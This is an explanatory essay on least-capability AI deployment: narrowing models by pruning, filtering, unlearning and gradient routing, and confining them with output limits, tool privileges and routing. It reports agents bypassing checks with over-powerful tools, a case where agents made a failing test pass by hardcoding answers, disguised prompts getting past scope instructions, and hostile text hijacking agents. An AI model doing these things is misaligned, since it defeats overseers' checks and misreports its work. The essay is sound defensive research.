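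In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues described changing their company's drug-discovery software to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons. They made none of the molecules, and producing and using such a weapon would require materials and skills that the software doesn't supply. Still, the software proposed these molecules even though it couldn't hold a conversation and would have scored very low on a measure of generality.

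Protein design tools raise a similar problem. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used such tools to redesign proteins of concern on a computer. Some of the redesigns got past the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. The software's developers then improved it.

Marcus's examples also fit this pattern. Waymo's software won't blackmail anyone, but a fault in it could kill someone. A narrow system can do fewer kinds of harm, but how much harm it can do depends on its domain and what it controls. A general model can add to the danger by helping someone without specialist training use a specialised tool.

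The table compares four types of model on these risks. Its entries describe tendencies, because training data and permissions can matter more than the type of model.

| Type of model | Helping with harmful requests | Following hostile text | Misalignment from fine-tuning | Possible size of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch for one task | Only within its task | Limited to wrong outputs on its task | Not a concern if nobody fine-tunes it further | Very small for email labels, very large for toxic molecules |
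| Small general model, fine-tuned | Often more willing than its base model, by a little or a lot | No reliable protection from being small | Possible with bad examples, rare with good ones | Depends on its remaining abilities and its permissions |
| Mid-tier general model | Varies by model; proprietary models did better than open ones in the robot test | No reliable protection from being less capable | Arises only if someone fine-tunes it on bad examples | Sometimes close to a frontier model's, as with Haiku 4.5 |
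| Frontier general model | May refuse more often, but people have bypassed its safeguards | Still vulnerable, and a successful attacker gains a stronger model | Arises only if someone fine-tunes it on bad examples; the largest open models were most affected by insecure code | Potentially the greatest across many domains, if it has the permissions |

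## Can a model be made with only the capabilities a task needs?

Developers can make a model much worse at a few chosen subjects, but they have no established way to reduce a capable language model to one task and confirm that its other abilities are gone. This is difficult partly because a model may have to learn many other things to learn one task, and partly because a trained network doesn't store each skill in a separate place.

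### A task that networks learned only with broader training

Michaud and colleagues demonstrated the first difficulty with an artificial puzzle called compositional multitask sparse parity. A network receives a string of ones and zeros. The first few digits are switches and the rest are data. Each switch has its own fixed group of data digits. When one or more switches are on, the network has to count the ones in all their groups together and answer 1 if the total is odd or 0 if it is even. It has to learn which digits belong to which switch from examples with correct answers.

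Suppose there are two switches, A for the first three data digits and B for the last three, and the data are 101111. With only A on, there are two ones, an even number, so the answer is 0. With only B on, there are three, an odd number, so the answer is 1. With both on, there are five, so the answer is 1. A network that already has the two smaller answers can combine them to get the third, because 0 + 1 is odd.

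The main experiment used four switches and 64 data digits, with four digits for each switch. Each of the four simple subtasks therefore depends on four digits, while the composite task, with every switch on, depends on 16. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the answers to the simple subtasks, the composite answer is

$$y = (p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + p_4) \bmod 2$$

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four simple subtasks and the composite task. Of these, 27 learned the composite within 2 billion examples, typically after fewer than 200 million. When the researchers trained 40 networks on the composite alone, none learned it within 2 billion examples.

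The composite task is so hard to learn directly because finding only some of the relevant digits doesn't improve a network's answers. Even with 15 of the 16, it does no better than guessing, since the missing digit changes the answer half the time. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 digits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose the four that a simple subtask uses. Networks don't try these choices one by one, but the difference gives a rough idea of how much easier the subtasks are. A network that has learned all four subtasks only has to combine their answers.

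The effect of depth fits this explanation. Networks with two hidden layers, which could count in the first layer and combine in the second, learned the composite more often than networks with one (27 out of 40 against 19) and much faster. Widening the single layer until the network had about as many weights as the two-layer one didn't help. But the explanation is incomplete, because even single-layer networks learned more readily from the mixture than from the composite alone.

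Language tasks may similarly build on simpler skills. To recognise that a solicitor's letter disputes a refused payout, the insurer's sorter has to handle negation, legal phrasing and references to earlier letters. A few thousand claim emails contain few examples of each, while general text contains a huge number. This could be part of why general models do so well on narrow tasks.

However, Michaud and colleagues call their puzzle "fairly contrived" and say they don't know whether real tasks show such strong effects. They point out that self-driving cars don't need training on a broad collection of text. An email classifier can improve gradually without first learning anything broader, because learning just the word "windscreen" is enough to get some motor claims right.

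### Cutting a general model down

Even if a model needs broad training to learn a task, it may not need to keep everything it learned. Pruning deletes parts of a trained network, such as individual neurons. To decide what to delete, Michaud and colleagues gave each part *g* a score:

$$s_g = \left|\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta) - L(\theta_g^*)\big]\right|$$

Here *L* is the network's error on an example of the wanted task, *θ* is the full set of weights, and *θ*ₓ (with *x* = *g*) is the set after deleting that part. A low score means the task hardly depends on the part, so the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring parts first. They then repaired the damage with recovery training (further training on the wanted task).

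This would work well if each skill had its own neurons. To test whether that happens, the researchers trained small networks on two separate families of parity subtasks and tried to keep only one family. The unwanted skill often came back with a little more training, and how much came back depended heavily on the network's random starting weights. The two families used different data digits, so the task didn't require the network to mix them, but ordinary training doesn't reward a network for keeping skills apart.

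A penalty during further training gave a cleaner result. The researchers trained the network on the wanted family while also penalising

$$R(\theta) = \sum_{g}\sqrt{\sum_{i \in g}\theta_i^2}$$

which adds up the overall size of the weights in each part. The cheapest way to reduce this total is to shrink whole neurons to almost nothing, so only those that the wanted skill needs tend to survive. After this training, the researchers could prune more of the network, and they couldn't restore the unwanted skill at any level of pruning. This comes close to a model with only the capabilities it needs, but the network was tiny and had only two families of skills to separate.

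Michaud and colleagues also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, to predict the next token in Python programs. For a given size and accuracy, pruning and recovery needed much less data than training a new model on Python or distilling one from a larger Llama model. Pruning also worked better than distillation for recognising handwritten even digits. The pruned Llama kept much of what the original had learned, so the comparison is useful to someone who can already download a general model, but it doesn't count the original model's training.

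Choosing carefully which parts to remove made little difference after recovery training. Models pruned at random started out worse but caught up. In one comparison, when the carefully pruned model had returned to the original's error of about 1.3, the randomly pruned one was at 1.301. The language model doesn't seem to have separate "Python" and "non-Python" neurons, or at least this scoring method didn't find them.

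The researchers tested the pruned language models only on Python, so they showed that the models were smaller but not that they were narrower. Random deletion can't target unwanted abilities, so its success is a reason to suspect that pruning left some of them intact. Recovery training on Python may have weakened other abilities, but the parity networks show that a weakened skill can be easy to restore.

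### Leaving material out of training

Most research on limiting what models can do aims only to remove a few dangerous abilities. The most direct way is to leave the relevant material out of the training data.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered knowledge related to biological weapons out of training data. Their software flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms, and a small classifier then decided whether to discard it. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Filtering used less than 1% of the total computing power.

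On a test where the filtered models rated each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, on about 300 million tokens, meant to teach them the missing knowledge. They were more than ten times as resistant as finished models to which the researchers had added safeguards for comparison. An attacker who can run 10,000 steps can probably run more, so the main obstacle may be getting suitable text. The text for this experiment came from a research dataset and tests that cost over $200,000 to make.

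Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid one of the safeguards added after training. This matters to deployers that fine-tune open models, since even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals.

Filtering has two weaknesses. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers put it in the prompt, so an agent with a search tool might look up what its training data left out. Filtering also seems to work better for precise knowledge than for general tendencies, such as producing toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a tendency can arise without any particular facts.

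Discarding whole documents also wastes useful text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested removing individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. The largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was trained with the medical tokens hidden. It predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were filtered. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and lost a little ability in biology, but none in other subjects.

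Filtering became more effective as the models got larger, which is encouraging, although all of them were far smaller than a frontier model. Rathi and Radford also found that the filtered model could still learn to refuse medical questions, and after the same training it refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered model. A model can therefore recognise a subject even if it has little knowledge of it. However, the filter targets text about medicine, and a model may gain medical ability from other text.

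Software security may be a harder case. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese AI company Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without these cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%, so the cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement.

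The timing of the cuts may explain part of this. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as K3 with further training, so cuts to that training couldn't remove what K3 had already learned. The other likely reason is that exploiting a flaw takes many of the same skills as ordinary programming, such as reading unfamiliar code and working out why it fails. Moonshot wanted the model to be good at programming, and it scored 65.7% on one coding test, almost level with Claude Opus 5.5. If hacking ability comes largely from programming ability, removing texts about hacking has a limited effect. The published scores don't show which explanation matters more.

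### Unlearning, and why it often doesn't last

Training a new model is expensive, so researchers have also tried to remove abilities from finished ones, which is called unlearning. They usually fine-tune the model on two sets of examples, one of what it should forget and one of what it should keep. A widely used method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), scrambles the model's internal activity on the first set while preserving it on the second.

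Initial test results can make a capability look more thoroughly removed than it is. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, a model treated with RMU initially did worse on medical text than the filtered models, but it relearned the subject much faster. At the largest size, it caught up with an ordinary model using about a thirteenth of the medical text that the model trained with hidden tokens needed.

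In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages, until the two gave almost identical predictions. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on some Korean text, the bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it.

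The researchers also trained a network with random starting weights to copy the same outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The bilingual model's weights had evidently kept traces of Korean that no longer showed in its outputs. The same thing happened when the researchers tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

This suggests a remedy. A developer can make a model unlearn an ability, then distil the result into a blank network, which learns from the outputs and doesn't inherit the old weights. Because starting from nothing is expensive, Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

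$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

*N* is random noise, *β* sets its strength, and *α* sets how much of the old weights it replaces. At *α* = 0 the copy is undamaged, and at *α* = 1 none of the old weights remain. Distillation then repairs the copy. More damage makes the unlearning more durable, but the repair takes more computing power. In the strongest version, the models resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used 60–80% as much computing power. The method also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering has to classify all of it.

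The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. Its unlearning of weapons-related knowledge became more durable, but its score on a broad knowledge test fell by 4.88%. Lee and colleagues think they repaired the model with too little text, only 0.015% of the amount used in its original training. A developer that already distils its large models to make cheaper ones could add unlearning beforehand at little extra cost.

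Distillation may leave fewer unwanted abilities behind than pruning, although pruning needed less data in Michaud and colleagues' experiments. The weights that remain in a pruned model may contain traces of other skills, whereas a blank student model distilled on Python inherits none of the teacher's weights. Their tests covered only the wanted task, so they can't show whether distillation does leave fewer unwanted abilities.

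### Putting a skill where it can be deleted

With gradient routing, developers choose before training where the network will store a skill, so they don't have to find it afterward. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, which specifies how to adjust the network's weights to reduce its error. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments so that examples of an unwanted subject mainly change one chosen region of the network. After training, the developers delete that region, then repair any damage with a little more training on other subjects.

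In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the subject of forests and trees from a small model trained on children's stories. When they had labels for only some of the stories on that subject, routing removed it more thoroughly than filtering out the labelled stories did. The likely reason is an effect they call absorption. Once the part of the network chosen to handle the subject starts to do so, it also helps with unlabelled stories, so the rest of the network has less to learn from them. With filtering, any story that is missed trains the whole network.

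In a model with 0.7 billion weights, the researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology, including "virus" and "vaccine", to one region. They deleted that region, repaired the model, and then tried to restore its knowledge with two biology texts. Its error remained 0.182 higher than before the deletion on biology texts, but only 0.032 higher on ordinary text. Most of the difference remained when the researchers left the 20 tokens out of the measurement, so the method had removed more than the model's knowledge of those tokens.

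The method is sensitive to the choice of data, region and strength, and it can damage abilities the developer wants to keep. Cloud and colleagues also point out that some abilities overlap. Much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology, so removing the weapons ability may harm the model's general ability in biology, whatever the method.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed an improved version in *Beyond Data Filtering*. Examples that clearly belong to the unwanted subject change only a reserved set of weights. For clearly harmless examples, the reserved weights are switched off, so the model learns to work without them. Uncertain examples train the whole network. They used this method to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of performance on other subjects, the model performed worse on biology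 than models trained on filtered data. Reaching the same general performance took about 6% more computing power.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on biology until it caught up with an ordinary model. This took 92 million tokens, compared with 13 million for a model treated with RMU. Filtering did about as well, at 85 million or 92 million tokens depending on how strict the filter was. The method's advantage over filtering is therefore that it tolerates wrong labels better, which could help a developer with trillions of tokens to classify.

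### Removing a few abilities and keeping only a few

Filtering, unlearning and gradient routing all require the developer to specify what to remove. The insurer can easily collect examples of email sorting, the skill it wants to keep, but it can't collect examples of everything else a model might be able to do.

Filtering the training text to keep only one subject doesn't solve this, because it discards almost all of the text, whereas removing one subject discards only a modest share. The developer is then training on the narrow task alone, as in the parity experiment where no network succeeded. For a demanding task, a more promising approach is to train a model broadly and then narrow it, either by pruning it or by distilling only the wanted task into an untrained network.

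| Method | Starting point | Examples the developer needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the task alone | Blank network | The wanted task | May fail if the task builds on simpler skills |
| Distillation on the task alone | General teacher and blank student | The wanted task | Needed more data than pruning |
| Pruning and recovery training | General model | The wanted task | Other abilities may survive |
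| Filtering | Blank network | The unwanted subject | The model can still use material in its prompt |
| Unlearning | General model | The unwanted subject and some of what to keep | Brief fine-tuning can undo it |
| Unlearning, then distillation | General model | The same | Can cost most of a full retraining |
| Gradient routing | Blank network | The unwanted subject, even if some labels are missing | Can damage wanted abilities |

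Checking the result is also harder. A developer that has removed a model's virology capabilities can test it on virology, but to confirm that only email sorting remains, the developer would have to test for every other ability, including ones nobody has thought of.

The relearning experiments offer a more practical test. The developer could fine-tune the narrowed model and an untrained network of the same size on a sample of unrelated subjects, then compare how quickly they learn. If the narrowed model learns chemistry no faster, it has probably kept little that would help a chemist. It would still learn faster in any subject that involves reading English, because sorting emails also requires that.

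An insurer can get part of the benefit more cheaply by replacing a small open model's output layer with one that produces twelve scores. The resulting classifier can't write text, but the remaining weights may still hold much of what the original model learned, and someone with access to them could try to recover it.

### Many specialised services or one general ability?

How far a model can be narrowed without becoming worse at its task depends partly on what general ability consists of. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that AI could come to perform any task without any single system that does everything. Developers would provide many services, each for a bounded task. Some of these would design and train new services for tasks that no existing one could do, so the collection as a whole would be general.

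Michaud and colleagues cite Drexler's report to support a safety argument similar to Carlsmith's, that people may be less likely to lose control of a collection of narrow tools.

Drexler's services are specialised in what they do, but they can still have broad knowledge. A translation service has to know a great deal about the world, but it only translates. By this standard, an email sorter that can only return labels is a specialised service even if it runs on a frontier model. Drexler's proposal therefore doesn't depend on removing all excess capability.

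The opposing view is that strong performance on hard tasks comes from one general ability to reason and learn. Michaud and colleagues describe the disagreement in terms of a model's internal structure. If a model's abilities come from many separate circuits, each for a particular kind of task, developers should in principle be able to move the relevant circuits into a smaller model without losing performance. If its abilities come from a single algorithm, it may be difficult to build a narrow system as strong as a general one.

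The evidence so far fits a mixture of the two. Rathi and Radford removed most of a model's medical ability with little effect on other subjects, which suggests that much knowledge is separable. Kimi K3.1 Pro remained good at hacking after Moonshot removed hacking material, which may mean that skills such as finding errors and making plans are much harder to separate. The success of random pruning doesn't favour either side. The two families in the parity networks were unrelated and still became entangled, so skills can share neurons without sharing an algorithm.

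Pruning experiments on harder tasks would be more informative. Researchers could take a strong general model and, for each of several tasks, look for the smallest part that matches the whole model on that task and has no head start in relearning others. The tasks could range from sorting emails to debugging large programs and proving theorems. If a small part is enough even for the hardest tasks, that would support the idea of separate circuits. If harder tasks need larger parts, up to nearly the whole model, a unified ability becomes more likely, although a poor pruning method could produce the same result.

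A second experiment could test whether broad training is necessary. Researchers would train two models with the same computing power, one on a normal mixture of text and the other on the same mixture with law, history and fiction replaced by more mathematics. If the second model were worse at hard mathematics, and the added text was equally good, the first model must have learned something useful from the unrelated subjects that the extra mathematics did not provide.

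## Can a general model be confined to one task when it is deployed?

A deployer can tightly limit what a general model affects without removing its abilities. The most reliable limits are in the software around the model, which can reject any output outside a fixed set and withhold tools until a step requires them. Instructions in the prompt are weaker because they work only if the model follows them. Sending easy requests to a cheaper model saves money but doesn't confine the strongest model in the system.

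In the risk formula given earlier, instructions and filters lower *f*, the chance that safeguards fail, while restrictions on outputs and tools mainly lower *d*, the damage that follows a failure.

### Instructions in the prompt

The simplest measure is an instruction such as "answer only questions about insurance claims and decline everything else". It makes a chatbot less likely to stray from its task, but leaves all the model's abilities and permissions in place.

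In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well models follow such instructions. They wrote prompts for 21 narrow assistants, such as one for bank customers and one for medical appointments, and tried them on 20 open and 6 closed models. Each assistant received questions about its own subject and factual exam questions about other subjects. The researchers also had a language model disguise the exam questions as requests the assistant should accept. The table shows some of the English-language results.

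| Model | On-topic questions answered | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The leading closed models kept to their task best, though stronger models have since come out. This complicates least-capability deployment, because a deployer that switches to a weaker model to reduce excess capability may get one that strays more easily. Lei and colleagues found another disguise that got even two leading models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, to answer a coding question outside their assigned task.

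One lapse also made others more likely. As a human resources assistant, Llama-3.3 70B refused 69% of disguised questions at first, but only 3% after it had answered one. Adding a reminder of the original instructions after each user message raised Llama's refusal rate across all the assistants from 4% to 85% and barely affected on-topic questions. But with the same reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered only 57% of on-topic questions, down from 97%. A deployer therefore has to test whether the model refuses on-topic questions as well as whether it answers off-topic ones.

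Off-topic answers can cause trouble even when they are correct. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that should only explain how to use a clinical research platform. If a user asks it to recommend a treatment, even a sound answer could breach regulations or professional norms.

### Training a model to refuse, and filtering requests

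A deployer with access to a model's weights can train it to refuse everything outside a chosen scope. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024), Yunis, Huo and colleagues compared several ways to do this. In one experiment, they wanted a model with 7 billion weights to accept six kinds of language task, including summarising text and judging sentiment. They trained it to refuse mathematics and programming, then tested whether it also refused other kinds of out-of-scope request.

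| Method | Allowed requests refused | Mathematics and programming requests refused | Other off-task requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt only | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning on examples of refusals | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Filter that reads the model's internal activity | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Circuit breakers are a form of further training that disrupts the model's internal activity on unwanted requests and preserves it on wanted ones. The filter is a small, separate classifier that decides whether to accept a request. It does not change the model's weights.

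Fine-tuning taught the model to refuse the subjects in its training examples but not to recognise other off-task requests. Yunis and colleagues found that fine-tuning works best when the examples of unwanted requests are varied, and that circuit breakers work better when they aren't. Most methods needed few examples, sometimes only 128. Circuit breakers also resisted hostile prompts better than fine-tuning did, possibly because they change the model's internal activity throughout the prompt, while fine-tuning mostly changes it near the end.

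The insurer can't collect examples of every kind of unwanted request. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes a filter that needs only on-topic examples and can reject other requests or send them elsewhere. The paper warns that wrongful rejections may fall unevenly across topics or groups of users. A filter trained on typical claim emails might reject more messages from people who write English as a second language, or reject an unusual claim, such as the one about a drone in a greenhouse. The insurer should therefore send rejected emails to a person rather than discard them.

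A filter reduces the number of off-task requests that reach the model. It protects much less against instructions hidden in an otherwise genuine email, because an insurance claim about water damage is still on-topic even if someone has added a hostile sentence to it.

### Restricting the output

The insurer's software can reject any reply that isn't one of the twelve labels. Some services also let a deployer restrict the model, as it writes, to tokens that spell a permitted label. Neither method relies on the model following instructions, so both work as well with a frontier model as with a small one.

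Restricting the output to one of twelve labels also limits how much information can leak. Each label carries at most log₂ 12 bits, or about 3.6, and a 16-digit card number contains about 53. Even an attacker who completely controlled the model and could see every label would need at least 15 emails to extract one card number, whereas a single free-text reply would be enough.

The remaining risk is a wrong label, and the harm it does depends on how the insurer uses the labels. If the software automatically pays small windscreen claims, the label "windscreen" in effect authorises payment. The list of labels should include an "unsure" option that sends the email to a person, because otherwise the model has to choose a category even when none fits. If the model reasons before it answers, the software should not pass that reasoning to any program that might act on it.

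This method doesn't suit tasks that require free text, such as answering customers or summarising a claim.

### Giving an agent only the tools it needs

An agent has to act, so the deployer needs to confine it by limiting its tools. Agents with access to every tool often don't choose the least powerful one that works.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, any of which could complete it. To change an employee's manager, for example, an agent could use the normal personnel system or bypass its checks by writing directly to the database. The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones in 64.9% of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each did so in less than 10%.

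Errors made the use of powerful tools more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 tasks, but switched to a powerful tool after trying one ordinary tool in 13 tasks and after trying two in another 35. This matters because real software often returns temporary errors.

Labelling tools by how powerful they are helps somewhat. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on the same tasks with and without labels that rated each tool's power from 1 to 10. The labels reduced premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, but most models mainly delayed using those tools until the ordinary ones had failed. Combining the labels with an instruction to use the least powerful tool worked better. In the best case, the share of tasks completed without any powerful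 tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. Because almost half the tasks were still not completed that way, Parkinson and colleagues recommend using labels in addition to outside enforcement.

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* tests such enforcement. Its software hides risky tools until the agent needs them and has authorisation to use them. Each tool has a record of the facts it requires, the facts it produces, its risk level and any authorisation it needs. The software looks for the route to the goal with the lowest score:

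$$\text{score}(\pi) = \sum_{i \in \pi} c_i + \lambda \sum_{i \in \pi} \rho_i$$

Here *π* is a sequence of tools and *c* is a penalty of 1 for each tool used. The risk *ρ* is 0 for a tool that only reads, 1 for one that makes a reversible change, and 4 for one that sends, deletes or pays. The deployer chooses *λ*, the weight given to risk. At *λ* = 2, a one-step route that deletes a file scores 9, while a four-step route with no risky tools scores 4, so the software takes the longer route. It shows the agent only the next tools on that route, and withholds any risky tool that lacks authorisation.

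The benchmark had 100 tools and 182 tasks, with simulated results. The researchers first tested a simple program that followed every hidden instruction it could. With all the tools visible, every attack succeeded. When the software showed only the tools needed next, regardless of risk, 25% succeeded. With the full method, none did, and the program still completed every task. The researchers then tested seven commercially hosted language models, with 240 attacks on each. The rate of dangerous calls fell from 25% to zero for all seven, while average token use rose by about 17%.

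A model can't call a tool that the software withholds, so these results are less surprising than they look. The 25% rates are identical partly because a quarter of the attack tasks contained a dangerous shortcut. The experiment is better evidence that the restrictions can still allow legitimate work, though this depended on the setting, and at *λ* = 0.5 the program failed 11% of tasks.

The method can't stop an agent from misusing an authorised tool, or from sending an approved email with the wrong contents. It also fails if hostile text can forge the authorisation. In the benchmark, reading an email can count as confirming the recipient of a reply, a rule many deployers would want to tighten. An insurer could instead unlock the sending tool only after a claims handler approves the draft.

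### Limiting the computation inside the model

The measures so far, apart from extra training, leave the model itself unchanged. Rauba and colleagues propose least-privilege language models, which limit how much of the model's internal computation each request can use, without requiring a separate model for each level of access.

Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying numbers by large tables of weights. Rauba and colleagues replace some of these tables with a sum of simpler ones:

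$$W(g) = \sum_{i=1}^{g} b_i a_i^{\top}$$

Each term is a column of weights *b* multiplied by a row *a*. At the highest setting of *g*, the model uses every term. At a lower setting, it uses only the first *g* terms, so it can perform fewer computations. The researchers train the model at its highest setting and at randomly chosen lower ones, because only removing terms after training can make it unreliable.

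A monitor gathers information about the request, an allocator sets the value of the setting *g*, and an enforcer applies it inside the model. One allocator starts with a low *g* and raises it when the model seems uncertain. On a bracket-matching test, this allocator reached the required accuracy with a lower average *g* than always using the full model, but harder cases needed several passes through the model.

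The tests used small models. In a model with a billion weights, lower settings hurt performance on hard bracket problems more than on easy ones. In a model with half a billion, the researchers found settings for particular parts of the network that reduced performance in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology, with little damage to other subjects. At low settings, the researchers also had much more trouble recovering the suppressed information from the model's internal activity, which suggests the model was doing more than refusing to answer.

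Rauba and colleagues say that determined prompting or further fine-tuning might recover suppressed abilities. They don't know how widely suppression will work, or when it comes with guarantees. They also warn that companies or governments could use the method for hidden censorship or discriminatory access. The method requires control over the model's weights, so for now an insurer that uses a commercial API can't apply it.

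### Routing saves money but leaves the strongest model reachable

Routing applies a similar idea to whole models by sending each request to the cheapest model expected to handle it. Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) say that developers of tool-using agents tend to default to large models and overspend. Their router, Switchcraft, uses a small classifier to choose the cheapest model expected to call the right tool correctly.

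*Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026) describes an experiment on a banking benchmark. The same prompt can make different models prone to different failures, so Nambiar adapted the instructions to each model. One configuration also sent difficult situations to a larger model. Nambiar measured task success and the full cost of running the models at three budget levels, on tasks held back for testing.

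The 7% figure doesn't include developers' time, which could cost a small deployer more than it saves. The insurer spends $100 a month to sort 10,000 emails at 1 cent each, so the same proportional cut would save it $93 a month. If an engineer costs $100 an hour and needs ten hours to adapt and test the prompts, the insurer would take almost 11 months to recover the $1,000. Nambiar's method also requires a way to tell successful runs from failed ones.

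A cheap model's report that it has succeeded isn't reliable. *How to cut the cost of running AI agents* (Mane, 2026) describes giving agents a coding task on which the honest result was a failed test. In 10 of 13 configurations of models from one family, the agent made the test pass by writing the expected answer into the program. Mane recommends that no agent should review its own work.

Mane also found that routing by kind of work worked better than routing by difficulty. Frontier models handle judgement, meaning decisions about what is correct, and cheaper models carry out work that somebody has already specified. Mane counts a step as judgement if nobody can write the check for it before it runs. This rule is useful for an agent's varied steps but too strict for the insurer's sorter. Choosing the right label counts as judgement under the rule, but a cheap model may do it well, and the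 insurer can measure this on past emails.

Routing requests by difficulty creates a safety problem because the sender can influence which model responds. Suppose a router sends 95% of requests to a small model and 5% to a frontier model. The average capability in use is much lower than if the frontier model handled every request, which should reduce accidents caused by a powerful model going beyond an ordinary task. But someone who wants the frontier model can make a request long, technical or contradictory until the router treats it as hard, and an attacker who expects the small model to be easier to hijack can write a simple request. The system is therefore only as well protected against deliberate misuse as its weakest route.

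A deployer can reduce this problem by applying the same limits on outputs and tools to every route. It can also set a ceiling on model capability and have a person handle anything too hard for the permitted models. The ceiling matters much more for a public chatbot that answers in free text than for the insurer's sorter.

### How to find the least capable model that is good enough

A deployer needs a test set, a pass mark and an estimate of performance on rare cases to choose the least capable model that does the job. Large companies can do this thoroughly. Gibson and Elmalaha, in *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, describe an Airbnb classifier for detecting content that breaks the company's rules on transparent pricing. They tested it on 10,000 weighted examples not used in training. A tuned model with 2 billion effective weights matched frontier models' quality at about 1% of the cost.

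Small tests can make two models look equivalent when they aren't. AI Engineer (2026), in an account of a conference talk, reports that a router scored 90% and a premium model 95%. The speaker considered this difference close to the uncertainty of the AI judge, but didn't give the number of test questions. With 100 questions, a gap that size could easily be chance, but with 1,000 it almost certainly wouldn't be. The router also made twice as many errors as the premium model, which may matter more to a deployer than the five-point gap suggests.

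The insurer can start with the roughly 1,800 randomly chosen emails it needs to measure overall accuracy. Two handlers should label each email separately and then settle their disagreements, which often reveal unwritten rules. The insurer should set the pass mark before it sees any results. Its own staff's rate of misfiling emails is a sensible starting point, because a standard that no person meets may rule out every model.

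It also needs a separate pass mark for odd emails, which a good overall score can hide. Suppose it will accept an error rate of at most 10% on these, a stricter standard than either model met in the earlier invented example. If it tests *n* odd emails and allows up to *k* errors, it should choose these numbers so that

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, 0.1^{j}\, 0.9^{\,n-j} \le 0.05$$

The left side is the chance that a model with an error rate of exactly 10% passes by luck. A worse model would have a smaller chance. The table shows four tests that meet this condition, and how often a good model that gets only 5% of odd emails wrong would pass each one.

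| Odd emails tested | Most errors allowed | Chance that the good model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% |
| 61 | 2 | 41% |
| 103 | 5 | 59% |
| 180 | 11 | 81% |

A test with 29 unusual emails is enough to exclude a bad model, but it would also reject the good one more than three-quarters of the time. The insurer would then probably buy a stronger model than it needs. With 180 emails, it has a reasonable chance of recognising a cheaper model that is good enough.

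Odd emails make up 3% of emails, so the random sample of 1,800 would contain only about 54. To find 180 by random sampling, staff would have to read about 6,000 emails, which takes 200 hours at two minutes each. Having handlers flag odd emails during their normal work would take less time. About 300 arrive each month, so handlers could collect 180 in under three weeks if they noticed them all. Flagged emails may differ from the ones handlers miss, so the insurer should compare the results with those for the 54 in the random sample.

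Testing many models also makes it more likely that an unsuitable one will pass by chance. If five unsuitable models each have a 5% chance of passing and their errors are independent, there is a 23% chance that at least one passes. The insurer should therefore test the model it selects on a new batch of emails before relying on it.

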